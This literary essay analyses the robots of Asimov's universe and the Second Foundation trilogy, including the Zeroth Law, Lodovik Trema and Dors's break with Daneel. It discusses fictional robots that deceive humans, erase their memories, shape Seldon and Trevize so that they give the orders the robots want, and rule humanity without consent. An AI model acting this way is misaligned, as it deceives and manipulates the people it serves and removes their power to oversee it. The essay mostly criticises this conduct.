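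The Calvinians could avoid this by dropping the inaction clause, but Asimov had already tried that in his story "Little Lost Robot". People in the story work near low doses of gamma rays, which are reasonably safe for them but destroy the positronic brains of robots that keep rushing in to rescue them. The robots' makers therefore build some whose First Law only forbids harming people. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. Susan Calvin thinks altering the Laws is a terrible idea, so robots who revere her can hardly propose it.

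A better defense starts from what a robot knows. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Elijah Baley points out that the First Law really forbids a robot to do anything that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being, or knowingly to let one come to harm. On this reading, a robot must jump in if it sees a child in a canal, but it has no duty to act when it merely suspects that some policy will make people miserable in a thousand years, because it doesn't know of anyone who will come to harm.

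Psychohistory weakens this defense. In Bear's first chapter, Seldon looks at the curve of the Empire's decline and can almost see "a million billion faces" blurred beneath it. He can't name any of them, but if his equations are right, real people will suffer in the collapse. A robot that trusts the equations knows this too, and would have to decide whether the First Law covers a person it can count but can't identify. If it does, the inaction clause covers the whole galaxy, and a robot with three laws has nearly as much reason to interfere as Daneel has. This gives the Calvinians another reason to want to be rid of psychohistory. As long as nobody can predict the distant future, their laws oblige them to protect only people whose danger they can see.

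Even nearby dangers limit the authority that Calvinians want people to have. If a climber orders a robot to let her attempt a dangerous mountain, the First Law outranks the order, and the robot may have to keep her at home. To let her go, it must count the loss of her freedom as a harm and weigh it against the risk of a fall. Asimov's more advanced robots can make such comparisons. The Calvinians have an advantage here because a robot can ask the climber how much the climb matters to her, while Daneel can't ask humanity as a whole what it values, at least until Galaxia exists.

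### Why the Calvinians hide too

The Calvinians are hard to trust as champions of openness. They recruit in secret and plot against Seldon's mind, and in Brin's novel one of their factions carries him off, hoping to send him into the future. More damagingly, they accept the weakest premise in the Giskardian argument. According to Olson's review, all the robots agree that people would be harmed by learning of the robots among them, so they have kept even their wars with one another secret.

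The Calvinians can defend their secrecy by pointing out that they are fugitives. If they announced themselves, Daneel's robots would catch them within days, and nobody would learn anything. A persecuted group can believe in openness and still have to meet in secret, so it would be fairer to judge the Calvinians by what they would do if nobody were hunting them. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they agree with their enemies that the knowledge itself is harmful.

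Calvinians might instead tell people about Earth, Columbus and Einstein without revealing that robots still live among them. A Calvinian could copy Seldon's illegal children's encyclopedia and leave it in libraries across the Empire without showing itself. This would restore much of what people have lost. But the encyclopedia also mentions Susan Calvin, so readers would learn that their ancestors had built robots, and some would want to know where the robots had gone. Farad Sinter is already asking this on Trantor, with only the old legends to go on.

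## Robots without binding laws: Lodovik Trema and his allies

Lodovik Trema is a robot no longer bound by any laws in his brain. Giskardians and Calvinians disagree about which laws should govern robots, but both assume that robots need them. Brin describes Lodovik as a robot who "chose to act ethically, instead of having it compelled by rigorous programming". He comes to believe that humanity should be free to choose its own future, and he finds allies who think robots and humans should work out that future together.

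### The neutrino storm and the Voltaire sim

In Bear's novel, a botched hyperspace Jump between stars exposes Lodovik to a storm of neutrinos, according to Asimov Reviews. According to the publisher's description on Walmart's site, he is the only survivor of the accident, and the storm has "apparently" erased the template of the Three Laws from his brain.

In Asimov's later stories, the Laws are part of the mathematics of the positronic brain, and nobody can design a working brain without them. A roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* thinks it would take a century to redevelop the theory from scratch. By that standard, a storm that destroyed the Laws should also have destroyed Lodovik's mind. Bear's plot needs something closer to the idea in the early stories, where the Laws are safeguards that engineers can alter, as they do in "Little Lost Robot".

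Reviewers differ about what freed Lodovik from the Laws. Silver says the storm swept them away. Roddy Williams, in a 2014 review of Bear's novel on Goodreads, says the Voltaire sim altered him. Asimov Reviews gives both explanations, the storm in its review of Bear and an infection with a copy of the sim in its review of Brin. Silver also mentions that Bear teams the sim with the damaged robot, so the storm may have broken the Laws and Voltaire may have shown Lodovik how to think without them.

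In his fourth chapter, Brin explains why copies of Voltaire were loose in the galaxy. Forty years earlier, Seldon had made a deal to get the sims off Trantor. Millions of copies of Voltaire and Joan went into interstellar space, where supernova winds were supposed to blow them out of the galaxy, but a few stayed behind.

The cause of Lodovik's change matters because his claim to independence depends on whose opinions he holds. *Publishers Weekly*, in its review of *Foundation's Fear*, calls the Voltaire sim "supremely skeptical". If a robot is infected by Voltaire and then begins to doubt his master, he may only be repeating Voltaire's opinions. Joan's experience suggests otherwise. She tells Dors that her time linked to Voltaire changed her, though less than he had hoped. She learned some pragmatism but kept her faith. Williams's description of Lodovik's change as "a form of robotic exegesis"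 also sounds more like a robot rethinking his old beliefs than one receiving new orders.

### What Lodovik does with his freedom

Daneel first tries to repair Lodovik by having him secretly reprogrammed to ensure his loyalty, according to Bear's page for the novel. Daneel's robots have a hidden base for such work at Eos, the moon of a gas giant, where Williams describes an ancient robot with four arms and three legs who maintains them. Whatever the robots did to Lodovik didn't last. By the time of Brin's novel, Dors knows that his brain doesn't obey the Laws, and she can't understand why Daneel still trusts him with missions. One of these missions involved the thirty Calvinian captives, whom he saved from a reprogramming much like his own.

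Silver writes that Lodovik embraces the Three Laws on his own after losing them. Asimov had anticipated such a character in his early story "Evidence", in which Susan Calvin points out that decent people already behave much as the Laws require. They avoid hurting others, follow the instructions of doctors and teachers, and look after themselves. She reasons that someone who always keeps the Three Laws may be a robot or may simply be "a very good man". To an observer, a robot who kept the Laws by choice would look the same as a robot bound by them or a good man.

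The resemblance ends when keeping a law would do harm. Calvin allows that good people make exceptions, as in war or to save a greater number, and Lodovik can make them too. He very probably does, because Williams reports that he comes to see Daneel's protection of humanity as restrictive and suffocating. A robot who kept the whole First Law, including the ban on inaction, could hardly object to protection on those grounds. Lodovik can warn a climber about the weather on a dangerous mountain and let her go, while a Calvinian robot might have to stop her. His freedom to let people take such risks is the best thing about his position, and no robot with the First Law in its brain can fully share it.

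In Brin's novel, Lodovik uses his freedom mainly to change the mind of Dors, a loyal follower of Daneel. He offers her a truce "in the name of humanity" and gives her Giskard's head, from which she learns that no human had agreed to the Zeroth Law. He leaves her to judge this evidence herself, when he could have tried to force his way past her defenses on Smushell or gone after Seldon. But he chose the evidence and knew its likely effect.

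One Goodreads reviewer complained in 2021 that Lodovik does nothing with his freedom, and another, Phil Giunta, thinks Brin keeps him and Dors on the sidelines. The complaint has some basis. Lodovik shows that a robot without laws can behave decently toward one other robot, but we learn little from this about how he would behave with Daneel's power.

### Dors's argument for stopping him

Dors uses the First Law's ban on inaction to justify acting against Lodovik before he has done anything wrong. If his private ethics led him to hurt somebody, perhaps even Seldon, and she could have prevented it, she would have broken the First Law. She also invokes the Zeroth Law, because he might act against "our cause" and she treats that as a danger to humanity.

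Dors's fear is more reasonable than it may sound, because robots live so long. Suppose the chance that Lodovik will turn on somebody is one in ten thousand each year. Both robots might last another ten thousand years. The chance that he would do it at least once is then 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. A human with the same yearly chance would probably die without hurting anyone.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes and that nobody learns anything about Lodovik. If he behaves well for a century, Dors has good reason to lower her estimate. She could also keep watch on him, which would reduce the danger without killing him.

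Her argument also applies to every human being. Any of the Empire's quadrillions of people might decide to hurt somebody, and no law in their brains prevents it. Dors doesn't propose to destroy them, because the First Law protects humans, though not Lodovik. Olson notes that the robots in Brin's novel have no qualms about destroying one another. When Dors weighs the risk that Lodovik poses, the Laws give her almost no reason to spare him, however decent he is.

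Dors can see that Daneel is uncertain how to treat Lodovik, a machine that behaves more like a man. Kirkus Reviews describes Lodovik as "free to act and react as any human". If this makes him human enough for the First Law to protect, destroying him would be murder, which may be why Daneel hesitates. Daneel may also find it hard to condemn a robot for abandoning the original Laws, since he and Giskard reasoned their way past them. Brin doesn't settle the question in his opening chapters.

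Dors has no such doubts about Daneel, though the Laws didn't keep him from sacrificing Earth. Robots also wiped out alien species, which the First Law didn't protect because they weren't human. Daneel also interferes with human minds. Two Goodreads reviewers of Bear's novel, Trish and Jeremiah Johnson, complain that he holds entire conversations with people and then erases the conversations from their memory, though Asimov had made it clear how hard Daneel found even a small adjustment.

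A robot that keeps the Laws won't kill a man in a fit of temper or for his money, but Lodovik could in principle do either. Dors is right that a being who is free to choose can choose badly. But she is comparing him with an ideal lawful robot, when the real alternative is Daneel, who has done enormous harm while sincerely following his laws. Lodovik can at least ask whether a rule is wrong. The risk that he will choose badly gives Dors good reason to watch him closely, but it doesn't justify destroying him.

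### How Dors changes sides

Dors begins to act on her own judgment before Lodovik has shown her anything. When his invitation reaches her on Smushell, she has no time to ask Daneel for instructions. She checks that Klia and Brann are safe and tells herself that there is no reason not to go, but she still finds the decision wrenching. She is certain that the meeting is a trap and has just concluded that Lodovik is too dangerous to leave alone, yet she goes to hear him out.

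Dors defies Daneel's orders and hurries to Seldon because of what she learns from the gift. According to Giunta, she and Lodovik are then stuck aboard a ship in space for several chapters, which softens her distrust of him. By the end, she wants above all to be with Seldon once more before he dies, but Brin never writes their reunion.

She keeps her laws and still thinks the Zeroth Law is right. She is an awkward case for the third position because she turns against Daneel without first becoming free in Lodovik's sense. A robot with laws can evidently learn something and decide that her leader has served those laws badly. Lodovik's supporters could reply that she needed him to show her this, since Daneel's other followers had the same laws and hadn't asked whether he served them well.

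Asimov Reviews finds Dors's ultimate fate hard to believe, given her origins and her development even within Brin's novel. But her break with Daneel is easier to believe if her first loyalty is to Seldon. Daneel deceived Seldon about the facts behind his life's work, and Dors spent decades protecting Seldon's time for that work.

### Robots and humans in one body

Bear's page for the novel describes a young woman with psychic abilities, evidently Klia, who could join "man and robot" in a search for common freedom or in mutual destruction. Brin goes further by adding a faction of cyborgs, who combine human and robot parts in one body. Lodovik joins them, and Dors fights on their side after her rebellion. Kirkus Reviews lists cyborgs among Daneel's problems, along with viruses that drive whole planets mad.

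Giskardians and Calvinians argue about whether robots should guide people or obey them. Either way, one group gives the other orders. A cyborg is part human and part robot, so it has no separate master or servant. If its robot part remembers Earth, its human part does too, and nobody has to decide whether people are ready to hear about it. If it makes a disastrous choice, it suffers the consequences itself, whereas Daneel would see the results of a mistake about humanity from outside.

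Galaxia is also a merger, but it would absorb the whole galaxy into one mind, leaving people who disliked it with nowhere else to live. People can become cyborgs one at a time and remain individuals, and others can see how they turn out before deciding whether to follow. This seems a much better way to try something irreversible, provided that the people who join really choose to.

Cyborgs would make the First Law harder to apply, however, because a robot that must protect human beings has to decide whether a woman with a partly robotic brain is one. Robots in Mark W. Tiedemann's *Aurora* (2002), another novel set in Asimov's universe, similarly debate whether it is wrong to harm beings who are partly artificial. A robot without laws might not care whether a cyborg is human, but a Calvinian might refuse her orders because she is too much of a robot.

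The faction also has little to offer the quadrillions of people who don't know that robots exist. Until they hear of the partnership, they can't join it, and a small hidden group is again choosing for them. Brin leaves much of the idea undeveloped. The reviewer who wanted Lodovik to do more also complained that Brin never defines "cyborg", although one character is a "cyborg woman" and Lodovik wishes he had brought his "cyborg arms".

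### Allen's Caliban

Silver made a similar complaint in 1998, writing that Bear doesn't fully examine what a robot with no laws means or build on Roger MacBride Allen's authorized trilogy, which had already explored the subject. Asimov Reviews was kinder and said Bear handled Lodovik's story "sensitively and well". The two judgments are compatible, since Bear could treat Lodovik sympathetically without fully exploring the idea behind him. But the reviewers disagree about what Lodovik has lost. Asimov Reviews says he lost his moral bearings along with the Laws, while Silver says he chooses to follow the Laws again.

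Allen's three novels are *Caliban* (1993), *Inferno* (1994) and *Utopia* (1996). Asimov approved the outline before he died. The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban by Roger MacBride Allen* describes how the first novel opens. A robot, Caliban, switches on for the first time with one arm half raised and sees his maker, Fredda Leving, lying injured on the floor. He looks around briefly and walks out to explore the city, whereas an ordinary robot would send for help. He soon becomes the main suspect in the attack on her, and Sheriff Alvar Kresh hunts him. When people attack him in a "robot bashing", he injures several of them as he escapes.

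Caliban is a cleaner test than Lodovik because he never had the Laws. Lodovik followed them for a long time before he lost them, so his decency may be partly habit. The publisher's description on Open Library's *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* page calls Caliban a robot "without guilt or conscience" and with no knowledge of humanity. He has to learn what people are like, and the first ones he meets give him little reason to protect them.

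Leving also designs robots with four New Laws, to make them partners of humanity instead of slaves. These robots may not harm people but have no duty to prevent harm. They must cooperate with people but needn't obey them, and they may protect themselves even against orders. The fourth law tells them to do whatever they like within the other three. Simon Bisson, in his review *Isaac Asimov's Inferno*, contrasts their cooperation with the imperatives of the Three Laws. According to *Worlds Without End*, Asimov proposed the New Laws to Allen, but other accounts credit Allen or a discussion between the two. Whoever proposed them, Allen had worked out in detail a middle way between obedience and complete freedom several years before Lodovik appeared.

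*Utopia* puts all three kinds of robot in the same crisis. The government plans to steer a comet into the planet to dig a channel for a new sea, and the comet will land almost on top of the New Law robots' city. Simcor Beddle sets out to blow up the city before the robots can finish leaving, and then he disappears. Prospero, a New Law robot, has caught him and rigged a bomb to go off if he tries to leave. If Beddle stays, the comet will kill him. Prospero hopes to kill him this way without breaking the law against harming people.

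Donald, a robot with the original Three Laws, has to try to save Beddle, so he tells Dee, the robotic unit controlling the comet, that there are real people on the ground. Dee's operators had told it that the project was a simulation so that the First Law wouldn't interfere with its work. Dee shuts down at the news with the comet already on its way, so by doing what the First Law required, Donald has put many more people in danger.

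Caliban has no law telling him to help Beddle, who had meant to destroy a city of robots. He works out where Beddle is and sets off to rescue him, sending a message ahead that the situation is under control, although it isn't yet. Dee wakes and asks Kresh, now the planet's governor, whether he believes Caliban. Kresh once hunted Caliban as a suspect, but he says he believes him, and Dee agrees to guide the comet down. Caliban kills Prospero and gets Beddle out shortly before the comet hits.

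## Did any human consent to the robots' rule?

Robots have kept Giskard's head for about twenty thousand years. It can no longer think, but another robot can still read its memories, according to Fandom's page on Giskard. When Lodovik gives the head to Dors in *Foundation's Triumph*, she can see how Giskard and Daneel arrived at the Zeroth Law. She still thinks the law is right, but she is upset that the two robots went ahead, as Brin writes, "without consulting any humans at all".

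Dors has a personal reason to notice that Giskard and Daneel consulted no human. In Brin's fourth chapter, she remembers the decades when she could tell Seldon everything, and thinks that consulting a human "felt natural and right". Giskard and Daneel could have consulted the humans they traveled to Earth with: their owner, Gladia, and D.G. Baley, a trader captain descended from Daneel's old partner. Gladia had known Daneel for two centuries and could have listened to his full explanation in an evening.

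A Giskardian could say that the robots were carrying out human wishes. Han Fastolfe, who built Giskard, wanted Earth's people to settle the galaxy, and Giskard had quietly encouraged emigration since coming to agree with him. But Fastolfe was dead by the time of the crisis, and he had never asked anyone to poison Earth. The only living human who favored a slow poisoning was Levular Mandamus, the assistant whom Giskard allowed to start it. Mandamus was Earth's enemy, and Giskard then erased his memory of what he had done.

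Dors can consistently believe that humanity's good comes first and that Giskard and Daneel had no right to decide alone what that good required. An engineer may be right that a dam is about to fail and that the town below it must move, but she isn't entitled to burn down the houses to make people leave. She has to persuade them, and if they refuse, she may have to watch them stay. Daneel can't answer Dors by defending the Zeroth Law again, because she already accepts it and is asking who authorized him to act on it.

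Consulting people would also have tested the robots' reasoning. Carey notes that nobody checked Daneel and Giskard's flawed analysis against what humans wanted. If the robots had asked people about Earth, somebody might have proposed a public emigration program, or offered to go first.

Giskard's best excuse is that he had to act quickly against a plot to destroy Earth, and people might have died if he had stopped to hold a referendum. This excuses his silence on the day, but not the robots' silence during the long years that the poisoning took, when they could have told Earth's government what was coming and why, or during the twenty thousand years after that. The StoryGraph reviewer verkisto thinks Brin's novel excuses the robots by their results, since humanity did leave Earth and settle the stars, but finds their control of history "more horrifying than reassuring". Those results may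 show that Giskard guessed well, but no human had agreed to let him make the decision.

### Why the robots want orders

Daneel keeps seeking human approval, in a way. At the panel that Bear and colleagues published, Brin explained that the lower Laws still affect a Giskardian, "like an itch to be scratched", so a robot is more comfortable changing the human condition if a human has ordered the change.

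Because the Laws are nested, as Brin puts it, an order can break a tie. Suppose Daneel thinks two policies would protect humanity equally well and hurt equally few people, and a human has ordered the second. The Zeroth and First Laws give him no reason to prefer either, so the Second Law requires him to follow the order.

Asimov's early story "Runaround" suggests that a lower law can pull on a robot even when a higher one applies. A man on Mercury sends a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. His order is weak because he gives it casually, and the robot's makers have strengthened its Third Law, so the robot circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-preservation balance. By the same logic, a Giskardian who acts without orders would still feel the pull of the Second Law, and an order would bring some relief.

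An order can satisfy the Second Law without being meaningful consent, because the Law requires robots to obey human beings whether or not they understand the order or thought of it themselves. A robot who wants relief can choose a policy, find or raise a person who will favor it, and then ask that person for the order. Brin thinks the Giskardians did this with both Seldon and Trevize.

### Seldon's schooling

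Brin told the panel that the robots shaped Seldon's psychology so that he would be obsessed with predictability, then asked him to reduce human society to equations. The opening chapters of Brin's novel seem to hint at this. Unable to sleep, Seldon remembers a teacher at his boarding school on Helicon, his home planet. His childhood had been full of sudden traumas, and she was reliably kind. She taught him that people are predictable if you work out what they need and desire, and that someone who understands this will never be taken by surprise. In his memory she merges with Dors, although the teacher was dark, plump and matronly and Dors is sleek and tall.

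Brin doesn't say in these chapters that the teacher was a robot. But his publisher, Orbit, writes that after the last recording Seldon is, for the first time in his life, no longer "watched, nurtured and guided by robots". That would mean robots were already guiding him in his schooldays.

Asimov himself showed robots steering the young Seldon. In *Prelude to Foundation*, Daneel poses as both First Minister Demerzel and a journalist called Chetter Hummin. As Hummin, he warns Seldon that Demerzel is after him and keeps him on the run through one district of Trantor after another. Zompist points out that half of the dangers Seldon meets turn out to be artificial, because Demerzel was arranging a "Grand Tour" for a promising academic. By the end, Seldon is ready to work on psychohistory.

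Seldon's agreement is doubtful because the robots who wanted psychohistory may also have given him the wish to create it, without telling him. All teachers shape their pupils, though, and a boy with his talent might have become a mathematician anyway. Seldon eventually learns that Daneel and Dors are robots, but if his teacher was one too, Seldon doesn't seem to know it by the end of his life.

### Trevize's confidence

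Trevize's choice of Galaxia affects everyone in the galaxy, so it needs much better consent than one man's choice of career. At the panel, Joseph Miller found it interesting that after all Daneel's preparations, a human still had to make the final decision. He compared Trevize to the observer in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. The comparison suggests that the future stays open until a human settles it. But someone who measures a particle can't choose where it turns up, so the comparison gives Trevize less say than Miller seems to intend.

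Brin preferred to look at Trevize's choice from the robots' point of view. He said nobody could have a psychic power to always choose correctly, and that Asimov knew this. In his reading, the Giskardians raise Trevize to believe he is always right so that he will eventually order them to do what they have already decided. When Miller remarked that the future apparently had to belong to one of the two Foundations or to Gaia, Brin answered, "That's what they tell Trevize."

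Brin's reading is an inference, because Asimov never shows robots raising Trevize, and Trevize lives about five centuries after the events of the trilogy. It does fit what Asimov wrote, since the robots created Gaia and so one of Trevize's options is their own work. He also behaves oddly for someone who has simply been persuaded. Most people who disliked Galaxia as much as he does would reject it, but Trevize chooses it, assumes he must be right, and spends the whole of *Foundation and Earth* trying to find out why.

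A Giskardian can point out that Trevize finds an answer. Trevize still confirms his choice after meeting Daneel, so his second decision is much better informed than his first. But he learned much of this information from Daneel, and he still trusts his own judgment completely, so Brin's explanation fits both decisions equally well. This is also a weakness in the explanation, because Trevize might have acted in exactly the same way if ordinary parents had raised him and he had honestly come to agree with Daneel.

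Reger notes that Asimov's characters accept a galactic mind as the natural and desired course of history. If Brin is right, Trevize's acceptance is better evidence of his upbringing than of what humanity desires.

### Seldon and the archives

In Brin's novel, robots ask Seldon for permission to destroy records of the human past, and he grants it. He is traveling by yacht to investigate Horis Antic's soil map when rebels from Ktlina, a chaos world, seize the yacht and show him ancient spaceships containing many data capsules from that past. Robots then capture the yacht from the rebels and destroy the spaceships and the capsules.

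Seldon knows such records are valuable. He thinks the children's encyclopedia he owns holds more early history than all the Empire's scholars could pool. He also has personal reasons to fear the rebels. His adopted son, Raych, died in the violence on the chaos world Santanni, and Raych's wife and baby daughter vanished on a refugee ship. Years later, Seldon is still paying detectives to look for them.

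The robots didn't have to invent Seldon's fear of chaos. But Zompist, who read the novel in manuscript, thinks Seldon makes "rather shocking and even reactionary decisions" mostly because he trusts Daneel. Seldon agreed to the destruction of the capsules, which were some of the best evidence he was likely to see and might have allowed him to check what Daneel had told him.

A refusal would probably also have accomplished little. The robots already controlled the yacht, and the Zeroth Law would have let them overrule him if they thought the capsules endangered humanity. Brin's idea of an itch explains why they would want his permission even if they didn't need it.

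### A judge for Daneel

On the way back to Trantor, one of the rebels, Gornon Vlimt, turns out to be a robot from a Calvinian faction. His group takes Seldon to Chica, a city on Earth, and offers to send him five hundred years into the future, where, according to Asimov Reviews, he would judge Daneel. Kirkus Reviews adds that the robots would temporarily rejuvenate him first.

The date is probably deliberate. The Foundation Era (F.E.) calendar begins at about the time of Seldon's death, and Trevize chooses Galaxia in 498 F.E., so Seldon would arrive at nearly the moment Trevize is deciding. The Calvinians seem to want a second human opinion, from someone Daneel hasn't prepared for this question.

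Seldon would have some advantages over Trevize as a judge. He could compare what Daneel had told him with what had happened over five centuries. A no from him would carry unusual weight, because his marriage, his oldest friendship and possibly his schooling all inclined him to say yes. But the Calvinians had kidnapped him, which seems inconsistent with their respect for his authority. He would also owe them his health and his journey, and they would presumably choose what to show him first.

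Zompist mentions another robot sect with the "radical" view that humans should be consulted about their own future. Consulting them would be better than relying on one eminent man, if the sect asked enough people.

Seldon never travels to the future to judge Daneel's plan, because Daneel and Wanda, Seldon's granddaughter and a leader of his project, stop the Calvinians from sending him. Wanda has followed her grandfather to take him safely home, which is a good enough reason when he is old and ill. Daneel's part looks worse, because he is preventing a judgment of his own plan.

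### What the permissions are worth

One person's agreement can justify what robots do to everybody only if that person knows the relevant facts, has formed a view independently of whoever is asking, can refuse, and has some right to speak for others.

| Decision | Informed? | Independent of those asking? | Able to refuse? | Entitled to speak for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon develops psychohistory | Partly; Daneel deceived him about important facts | No, if robots shaped his interests | Probably | Not needed for mathematics, but needed for the Plan |
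| Seldon permits the destruction of the archives | Partly, for the same reason | Only in part; he had his own fear of chaos | He could say no, but the robots controlled the yacht | No |
| Seldon judges Daneel's plan (proposed) | Better than Trevize, if he saw the results | Doubtful; Daneel had guided him and Calvinians had kidnapped him | Unclear | No, despite his prestige |
| Trevize chooses Galaxia | Poorly at first, better after he meets Daneel | No, on Brin's reading | He could pick one of the Foundations instead | No |

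Neither Seldon nor Trevize has any right to speak for humanity. A Giskardian can fairly object that no one could represent quadrillions of people on a question such as whether to become a single mind. But the robots can't very well use that as an excuse, because they have prevented people from discussing the question. They helped to design the Empire, and they have made sure that hardly anyone in it knows they exist. Orbit's page for the novel includes a passage in a robot's voice with the line: "For their own sake, we have kept them ignorant".

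Publishers Weekly describes the humans in Brin's novel as "amnesiac creator-gods". Even if their ancestors had agreed to robot guardians, the present generation could not withdraw that agreement, because it does not know the guardians exist.

### The last conversation and the wager

Seldon has been waiting for Daneel since the novel's first chapter. He holds the stone that contains the encyclopedia and reminds his absent friend of Daneel's promise to answer all his questions. He feels he has earned explanations by doing Daneel's bidding for years. They meet for the last time after the events on Earth and talk about philosophy. In 2015, Brin called the meeting a "final and fateful confrontation".

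Daneel answers Seldon's questions too late for Seldon's earlier help to have been informed. By then, Seldon has recorded his messages, his followers are on their way to Terminus, and the capsules are gone. But he can still disagree with Daneel about the future. Daneel expects Galaxia to prevail, while Seldon thinks the second Galactic Empire will include both Foundations as well as Galaxia. Seldon bets that if he is right, there will be regularly updated editions of the *Encyclopedia Galactica* a thousand years from now.

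The *Encyclopedia* began as a cover story, but it makes a sensible test of whether the galaxy has become one mind. People need reference books because they don't all know the same things. A single galactic mind could rely on its own memory and wouldn't need new editions.

Seldon seems to have won his bet, judging by the editions of the *Encyclopedia Galactica* quoted in the novels' chapter headings. A note in Penguin Random House's *Die Foundation-Trilogie*, a German edition of Asimov's original trilogy, dates the 116th edition, published on Terminus, to 1020 F.E. Brin quotes the 117th, from 1054. Seldon makes his bet at about the beginning of the era, so both editions appear soon after his thousand years are up, and more than five centuries after Trevize chose Galaxia.

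It is less clear what he has won. The editions show that Terminus still has a publisher, but they don't show that Galaxia failed, since Seldon expected it to exist alongside the Foundations. The 117 editions also appeared over 1,054 years, an average of one every nine years, but the latest took thirty-four. A Giskardian might conclude that people are beginning to need the book less.

Reviewers read the ending differently. Carey thinks Daneel's plan appears to have triumphed, and that the remaining hope is for the first Foundation to prove stronger than Daneel or Seldon expected. Asimov Reviews is more optimistic and sees a way for human society to absorb Gaia instead of being absorbed by it. Zompist agrees that Brin suggests something like this, but complains that he doesn't explain how the arrogant Foundation of Trevize's time could become capable of it. Olson is satisfied with a hint and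 pleased that Seldon has the last word on which master humanity must accept.

The headings support Seldon's prediction that separate human minds will survive, but they don't suggest that people have learned about the robots. In Brin's extract from the 117th edition, the editors admit that little is known about Seldon's last days, but conclude that he evidently spent them "uneventfully", satisfied with his life's work. In fact, Calvinian robots kidnapped him, and Daneel came to say goodbye. More than a thousand years later, the editors don't seem to know about these events or about the bet that their work wins for him.

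## Could humanity govern itself?

If free people really do wreck their worlds, Daneel could answer Dors that he is like a doctor who restrains a delirious patient without waiting for consent. His defense therefore depends on why chaos worlds collapse, and the trilogy allows two explanations.

### Sark, Madder Loss, Santanni and Ktlina

John Jenkins, the reviewer at Asimov Reviews, calls the violent collapse of a chaos world "inevitable". In the opening chapters of Brin's novel, Seldon looks over a chart of outbreaks from the last two centuries and dwells on three. The experts of Sark revived the Joan and Voltaire sims from a half-burned archive and bragged about the wonders their new society would reveal, until it collapsed around them. Madder Loss seemed about to spread chaos across the whole galaxy, then abruptly died down. Santanni ended in the riots that killed Raych.

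The rebels who later seize Seldon's yacht come from Ktlina. Their leader, a programmer, revived the Joan sim on Trantor and fled when the debate on faith and reason went wrong. According to Jenkins, the rebels hope Seldon's search for the causes of chaos will help them reach new heights of human consciousness. They evidently want to know what goes wrong on worlds like theirs.

Seldon is a biased witness. He calls the experts of Sark conceited and the flare on Madder Loss prideful, and he lost a son on Santanni. Chaos also threatens his life's work. In Benford's *Foundation's Fear*, he feels that unpredictability is bad "for humanity, for his mathematics", and admits to himself that psychohistory is a fraud until he can rule chaos.

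Seldon began fighting disorder before he took office. According to TV Tropes on *Foundation's Fear*, he advised the Emperor to record executed rebels as "Moron One", "Moron Two" and so on, so that nobody could become famous through murder. As First Minister he brought in the Seldon Law, which kept outbreaks of disorder down for a while, though Brin's opening chapters don't explain its terms. Outbreaks had been rare in the Empire's early days, but by Seldon's old age they were growing more frequent and severe.

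Meanwhile, Seldon's followers are about to start rebellions of their own by sending agents to stir up secession in the remote provinces of Anacreon and Smyrno, where the Seldon Plan needs a crisis. Seldon sees the irony, but he tells himself that these revolts will be different because ambitious local gentry will lead them and they will fit his equations. People will presumably die in these revolts too, but Seldon seems to object less to violence when he can predict it.

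### Outgrowing the guardians

Brin described the same outbreaks much more hopefully at the panel that Bear and colleagues published. He said Benford depicts planet after planet having a renaissance, which Seldon sees as catastrophe. Brin called the comfortable Empire a perfect Petri dish for people ready to attempt the "singularity", the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for a point when technology advances too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Some worlds "go nuts", Brin said, but sooner or later one will succeed and leave the robots behind.

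A Giskardian can object that each failure kills people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A success might be dangerous too. If one planet became godlike, the other twenty-five million would have to live beside it, and Brin didn't explain why it would treat them well.

Brin's opening chapters contain some evidence for the hopeful view. Earth went through several chaos periods, so it must have recovered at least once. It was still inhabited and building robots when Giskard let Mandamus make it unlivable. But Seldon's encyclopedia also describes Earth's people cowering in enclosed cities in the twenty-sixth century, which could be a lasting effect of an earlier outbreak. They went on to found colonies, which lost contact with one another and sank into barbarism.

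Terminus is a better example. Brin told the panel that Asimov made it a dynamic, rather American world where individual initiative counts. In Asimov's novels, Terminus keeps inventing things for five centuries without burning out. A Giskardian would credit the Second Foundation, which secretly corrects the planet's course but doesn't stop its inventors. Terminus therefore suggests that even if people need some guidance, they may not need to be kept calm.

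### What Horis Antic's soil map shows

Brin doesn't define the "fifteen percent causation-correlation" between soil and chaos. If it means a correlation coefficient of 0.15, soil accounts for only about two percent of the variation in outbreaks, because that share is the square of the coefficient. If it means that soil accounts for fifteen percent of the variation, other causes account for the remaining eighty-five. Seldon is right to be excited in either case, because in a sample of ten thousand planets, a correlation produced by chance would usually be smaller than 0.02.

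Carey traces the pattern to "tilling". Before settlers arrived, something churned and ground up the soil of nearly every planet they would live on, making it fit for farming. The tilling spread outward just ahead of human colonization. It missed some planets, where much of the native life survives, and chaos tends to break out on those planets.

Seldon had already read about the tilling without recognizing it. His encyclopedia mentions frontier rumors of huge explosions in the night, just beyond the farthest explorers. The robots' machines probably caused those explosions.

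According to the StoryGraph reviewer verkisto, the worlds that robots plowed and prepared also have huge satellites that suppress independent thought, especially about robots and the technology needed to build them. The chaos worlds were never prepared and have no satellites. A planet's soil is therefore a sign of whether it has a satellite, though plowing wouldn't by itself make its future inhabitants calm.

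Jenkins, by contrast, puts an emotion-controlling device over every inhabited world. If he is right, missing satellites can't explain the soil pattern, so verkisto's account makes better sense of Seldon's clue.

Jenkins likes the machines that prepared the planets but doubts that the orbiting devices could have gone unnoticed for so long. A satellite that suppresses thoughts about robots might also suppress curiosity about itself, but pilots from worlds without satellites would arrive with their curiosity intact, and at least one of them should have asked what the satellite was.

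### The chaos disease and brain fever

The satellites might explain why most planets stay calm, but not why the others collapse. In the trilogy, an infection causes these collapses. Jenkins describes it as a virus, or something like one, that infests humanity and limits its ability to make spectacular technical progress. Publishers Weekly calls chaos a mental disease afflicting all humanity, and Kirkus Reviews mentions "chaos viruses" that drive whole planets mad. Olson writes that one or more diseases make high-technology societies unstable, but says he couldn't make out how.

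His confusion is understandable, because a disease that holds back invention should prevent the renaissances during which people are supposed to go mad. Two separate diseases would fit better. One candidate for the disease that holds back invention is "brain fever", which verkisto says strikes intelligent people around puberty and leaves them duller. According to the publisher's description of Bear's novel on Walmart's site, brain fever is deadly and is the source of Klia Asgar's mental powers. It may hold back most populations, while chaos may strike those that become inventive anyway, though this is a reconstruction.

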